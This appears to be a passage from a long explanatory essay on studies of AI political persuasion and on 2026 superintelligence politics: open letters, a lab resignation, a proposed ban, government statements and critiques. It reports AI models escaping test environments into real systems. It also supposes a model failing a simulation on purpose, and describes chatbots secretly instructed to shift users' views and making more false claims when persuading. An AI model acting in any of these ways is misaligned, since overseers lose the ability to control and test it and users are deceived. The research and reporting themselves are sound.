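| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a contest among 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and spent about 8 paid hours on research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
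| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

None of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. The improvement after coaching was small enough to be chance.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. The design also favored AI in some ways, because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and canvassers normally work face to face.

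Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In the last of these experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI increased it by 21 pence. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because 21 pence is a very small sacrifice.

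### Persuasion and accuracy

AI is most persuasive when it makes many factual claims, and the settings that produce the most claims also tend to produce more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check more than 466,000 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information to persuade people, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

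Researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than a reason the models are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers can probably reduce the falsehoods, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

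People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If voters can't tell true claims from false ones, the accuracy of political persuasion by AI will depend mainly on the companies and campaigns that run it. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, so the errors may not be spread evenly between parties.

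### From paid conversations to elections

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot, which voters outside an experiment can ignore. To test how much difference this makes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

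In one experiment, people used a chatbot for eight weeks. After the first four, researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues measured the effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, enough to take the same person to about the 51st. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed support by 21 percentage points. The hidden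 persuasion would have changed it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday questions about money and work, and after five weeks they started adding economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the users they were trying to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on those who did see it was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A short aside in a chat about something else is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased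 and were less willing to keep using it, so a real company would lose customers.

A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade, instead of just instructing it to, or by steering which sources it used. But basic income should have been an easy subject because few Americans have firm views on it. Most people have much firmer views on presidential candidates, and they also hear from the other side. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, and their best estimate of its persuasive effect in American general elections was zero.

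The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

Campaigns may get more from AI by mobilizing their supporters than by converting opponents. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, although the researchers compared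 only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. A campaign could win without changing anyone's mind if it got more of its supporters to vote, but signing a petition takes a minute, so these results may not apply to voting.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the audience matters. Suppose 2% of voters talk to a chatbot that supports one candidate, a tenth of them switch to that candidate, and 15% of the effect lasts until election day. About 0.03% of the electorate would then have changed sides. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of about six million decided the presidency, but not in most elections.

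That figure would be much larger if most voters regularly asked a chatbot about politics, but few seem to at present. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a recommendation on how to vote.

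## How the claim entered politics

In September 2026 a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic wrote a post on X that drew more than 110 million views within days, a far larger audience than any experiment on persuasion has had. Public events like this show what leaders say and what gets attention, but they don't measure what most people believe, because the people who sign letters, share posts and give speeches are self-selected.

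### Three open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

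This early political version of the argument about democracy concerned who decides to build AI, not whether elections would survive it. None of the leading laboratories announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, so the heads of all three companies were on record about extinction more than three years before the controversy of 2026. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not specify who should make decisions about AI or what they should do, so a company head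 could sign it without promising anything.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would need public support. The statement doesn't specify how anyone would establish that support, or whether it would have to come from one country or all of them.

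*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signers Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, along with a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Daron Acemoglu, whose theory explains democracy by the threat of revolt, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signers the institute announced did not include the three company heads from 2023.

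Even supporters disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell said it only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, a figure that counts everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option in the institute's own poll.

The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. The total has since passed 134,000, over four times as many as the 2023 letter received, but still only about one person in 60,000 worldwide.

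Other campaigners go directly to legislators. ControlAI reports in *Superintelligent AI* that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. It also says that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. If so, many of its supporters in parliament first learned about superintelligent AI from people who wanted to ban it.

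### The escapes and the resignation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Company leaders were publishing rival plans at about the same time, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that would test models before release, and Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for wide access because they feared that a few gatekeepers would otherwise control AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to develop international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond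 human control. The disclosures were one cause of this activity. Another was a Chinese company's recent release of Kimi K3, a model about as capable as the best American ones, which anyone could download and modify.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

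Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He wrote that the risk from present models was low, but that he feared what recursive self-improvement might produce. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

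Fortune says the post reached more than 100 million people, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives over 110 million views. The view count is the safer figure because one person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past the post without reading it.

Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An aircraft maker can work out risks from millions of past flights, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, and someone equally well informed might say 1% or 50%. The comparison is also too favorable to the companies in one way, because the public hasn't chosen to take the risk from AI, unlike airline passengers, who chose to fly.

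The political reaction was quick but fairly small. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who responded to Coxon by calling for regulation. All but three of the 22 were Democrats, and the 20 members of Congress made up less than 4% of that body. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill.

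### What attention follows

The press might cover superintelligence because AI has become more capable, because something has gone wrong, or because campaigners have asked it to. A content analysis, in which researchers classify many news stories, can help show which of these explains the coverage. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of British reporting on AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources worked in industry, about six times as many as in government. This suggests that the press mostly responded to what companies did, but the study predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general rather than superintelligence.

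The same method could show a peak in news coverage in September 2026 but not which event caused it, because news of a new ability, a campaign and a warning from an insider all came within six days, soon after the summer's incidents. On the 3rd, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. On the 8th, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution and Coxon resigned.

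However, warnings like Coxon and Hubinger's had been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and the company heads had signed the 2023 statement. The information alone therefore can't explain the reaction. The warning probably spread because it came from someone giving up his job, at a time when AI was visibly doing things it had never done before.

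On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". If officials and reporters adopt the new name, researchers who count how often newspapers use the word "superintelligence" will find it more often, even if nobody is thinking more about machines that outperform people.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) makes a different complaint about the press in *The Media Is Failing Us*, arguing that journalists keep giving a platform to people from one intellectual movement, among them Nick Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon. Torres adds that many of these journalists appear to know little about the movement's beliefs or its part in starting the race to superintelligence. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years, so they know it firsthand but also have a quarrel with it. They support the complaint with examples,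 and a content analysis could test it by counting who gets quoted and recording how reporters describe them.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill five days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have prompted it. Common Dreams links the announcement to the incidents in which AI agents broke out.

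They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

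According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet it.

The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. This makes the ability to end human dominance a legal test, but the test would be very hard to apply. A regulator can't check for this ability by letting a model try to disempower humanity, and a model that fails in a simulation may have recognized the simulation and failed on purpose.

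The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has failed to agree on much weaker rules. The Trump administration's main objection is China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, and the bill would direct the United States to seek an international ban. A ban would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data center used to train a model looks like any other. Inspectors would need some way of checking what the computers inside were doing.

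Sanders evidently thought most politicians were still avoiding the subject. On the day he unveiled the bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

### What governments have said and what they have done

Several governments said in late 2026 that humans must keep control of AI, but none of those statements created a legal duty.

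| Event | Date | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | It did. Companies had to report on their largest models until Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | Yes. Developers must disclose safety protocols and report critical incidents. |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI | August 2026 | Yes. The European Commission can evaluate models and fine their providers. |
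| Governor Newsom's executive order | September 2026 | Yes, but it binds California's own agencies. |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | No, unless Congress passes it. |
| Trump and Xi's talks | September and November 2026 | No. |
| *Qiushi* essay | November 2026 | No. |
| Burnham's call for human control | November 2026 | No. |

The binding measures mostly cover disclosure, testing and incident reporting, and none bans building superintelligence. Gavin Newsom's order, for example, speeds up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

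Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met twice. After the first meeting, at the White House in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

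They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but described none, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

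That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses essays in *Qiushi* to tell officials which ideas are acceptable, so this one probably matters more than an ordinary opinion article, but it is not policy.

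On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham indicated that countries should agree on principles before Britain passes a law, so for now his government requires nothing new of AI companies.

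These statements are about human dominance, and none of them specifies which humans should be in control. The Chinese government could promise human control of AI and keep that promise without holding a competitive election, because AI that obeyed the Communist Party perfectly would be under human control. A worldwide agreement on human control would protect people from rule by machines, but not from rule by a small group with loyal AI, which Tom Davidson fears.

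American state politicians have mostly proposed ordinary regulation. In September, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and he has also treated the question as a religious one about dominion. In the Book of Genesis, God gives people dominion over every living thing on Earth. On that view, human authority comes from God and doesn't depend on superior intelligence, so a more intelligent machine could never inherit it. The argument will persuade only people who share the belief, but a great many American voters do. Like David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, it doesn't get weaker as AI improves. However, it can't prevent a loss of control, because a machine might be able to rule without having the right to.

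### The votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count for the total. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

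These votes bind local governments more firmly than most of what national leaders said that autumn, but they are weak evidence that voters fear superintelligence. Opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and people who cared only about those would have voted the same way. Suppose a measure like this passes 90% of the time in towns where people have only those concerns, and 95% of the time in towns where they also fear superintelligence. If the two kinds of town were equally common, learning that a measure had passed would raise the chance that people in that town feared superintelligence from 50% to only 51%.

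The towns were not a random sample either, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a company wants to build nearby and residents have organized against it. Axios points out that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before human extinction became a mainstream subject. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year.

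Some politicians connect data centers with the danger of AI. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) proposed to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI, and his first reason was that experts had warned of catastrophe. Some voters in November probably thought the same way. Better evidence of that would come from a town that opposed data centers even when they threatened only other people's power and water, or from a ballot measure on superintelligence.

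### Whether the warnings serve the companies

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence is mainly a way for technology companies to gain power. In his account, the people who warn most loudly are building what they warn about, which makes them seem indispensable as humanity's guardians. The prospect of humanity's last invention also justifies enormous valuations for companies with no clear path to profit. And if a less careful rival might build superintelligence first, going faster seems like the safe choice, which leaves the public no time to deliberate.

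O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also argues that the subject draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Software directs and times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of violence and abuse to train filters. He points out that Executive Order 14110 mentioned workers and civil rights but put its strictest requirements on developers of very large future models.

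His best evidence about the companies is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, over doubts about his candor. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days. The nonprofit board was supposed to put humanity's interests before investors', and it failed the first time it seriously tried to restrain him.

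Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Torres also objects to the companies' power. O'Sullivan considers superintelligence speculative, but Torres thinks the danger is real and that the companies have no right to impose it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Torres also thinks some people in the industry would welcome the end of human dominance. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program needed only to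 start a computer's main software.

Other critics see the warnings as marketing or needless panic. The Daily Wire calls Coxon's resignation "an op" meant to bring in regulation that would shut out Anthropic's competitors. It notes that he had worked at Anthropic for only about five months, that the company was preparing to sell shares, and that officers of three campaign groups shared his post within 15 minutes. It traces money for those groups to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It also complains, with some justification, that Coxon never explained how AI could get from hacking a website to destroying humanity.

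None of this shows that Anthropic arranged the resignation. People who already agree about AI tend to know one another and share one another's posts, and Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anybody. He also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, which the company would be unlikely to want just before selling shares. Bores's evidence also counts against this theory, since a company that wanted regulation to crush its rivals would be less likely to fight mandatory audits. The Daily Wire itself concludes that people should take the concerns seriously, whatever the motives behind them.

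Coxon reports that executives soften their language for the press and express fear privately, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. VandeHei and Allen spoke with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened, although they admit that the warnings are impossible to verify. These accounts are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to join an AI company.

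People with much less to gain have given similar warnings. Hinton left Google to speak freely. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Russell and Yoshua Bengio have spent their careers mainly at universities, and Norbert Wiener published his warning in 1960, when there were no AI companies to promote. These people have reputations and research funding to think of, and many of them have influenced one another, so a hundred signatures represent fewer than a hundred independent opinions. But the companies' profits can't explain why they are worried.

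O'Sullivan's claim that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms has not held up well either. In experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make people care less about AI's existing harms. Trump revoked the executive order, and Congress has passed little on either catastrophic risks or present harms. O'Sullivan also wrote that human-level AI always seems to be a couple of decades away, but many forecasters have moved their predicted dates much closer since 2020.

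O'Sullivan is more convincing about who should decide. He argues that citizens can judge whether the police should use software that predicts crime, or whether anyone should pursue AGI at all, without understanding how engineers train a model. He suggests making developers prove that a system is safe before they deploy it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Sanders proposes much the same, and the signers of October 2025 proposed roughly the same, though O'Sullivan would presumably accuse the signers of spreading the story that gives the companies their power.
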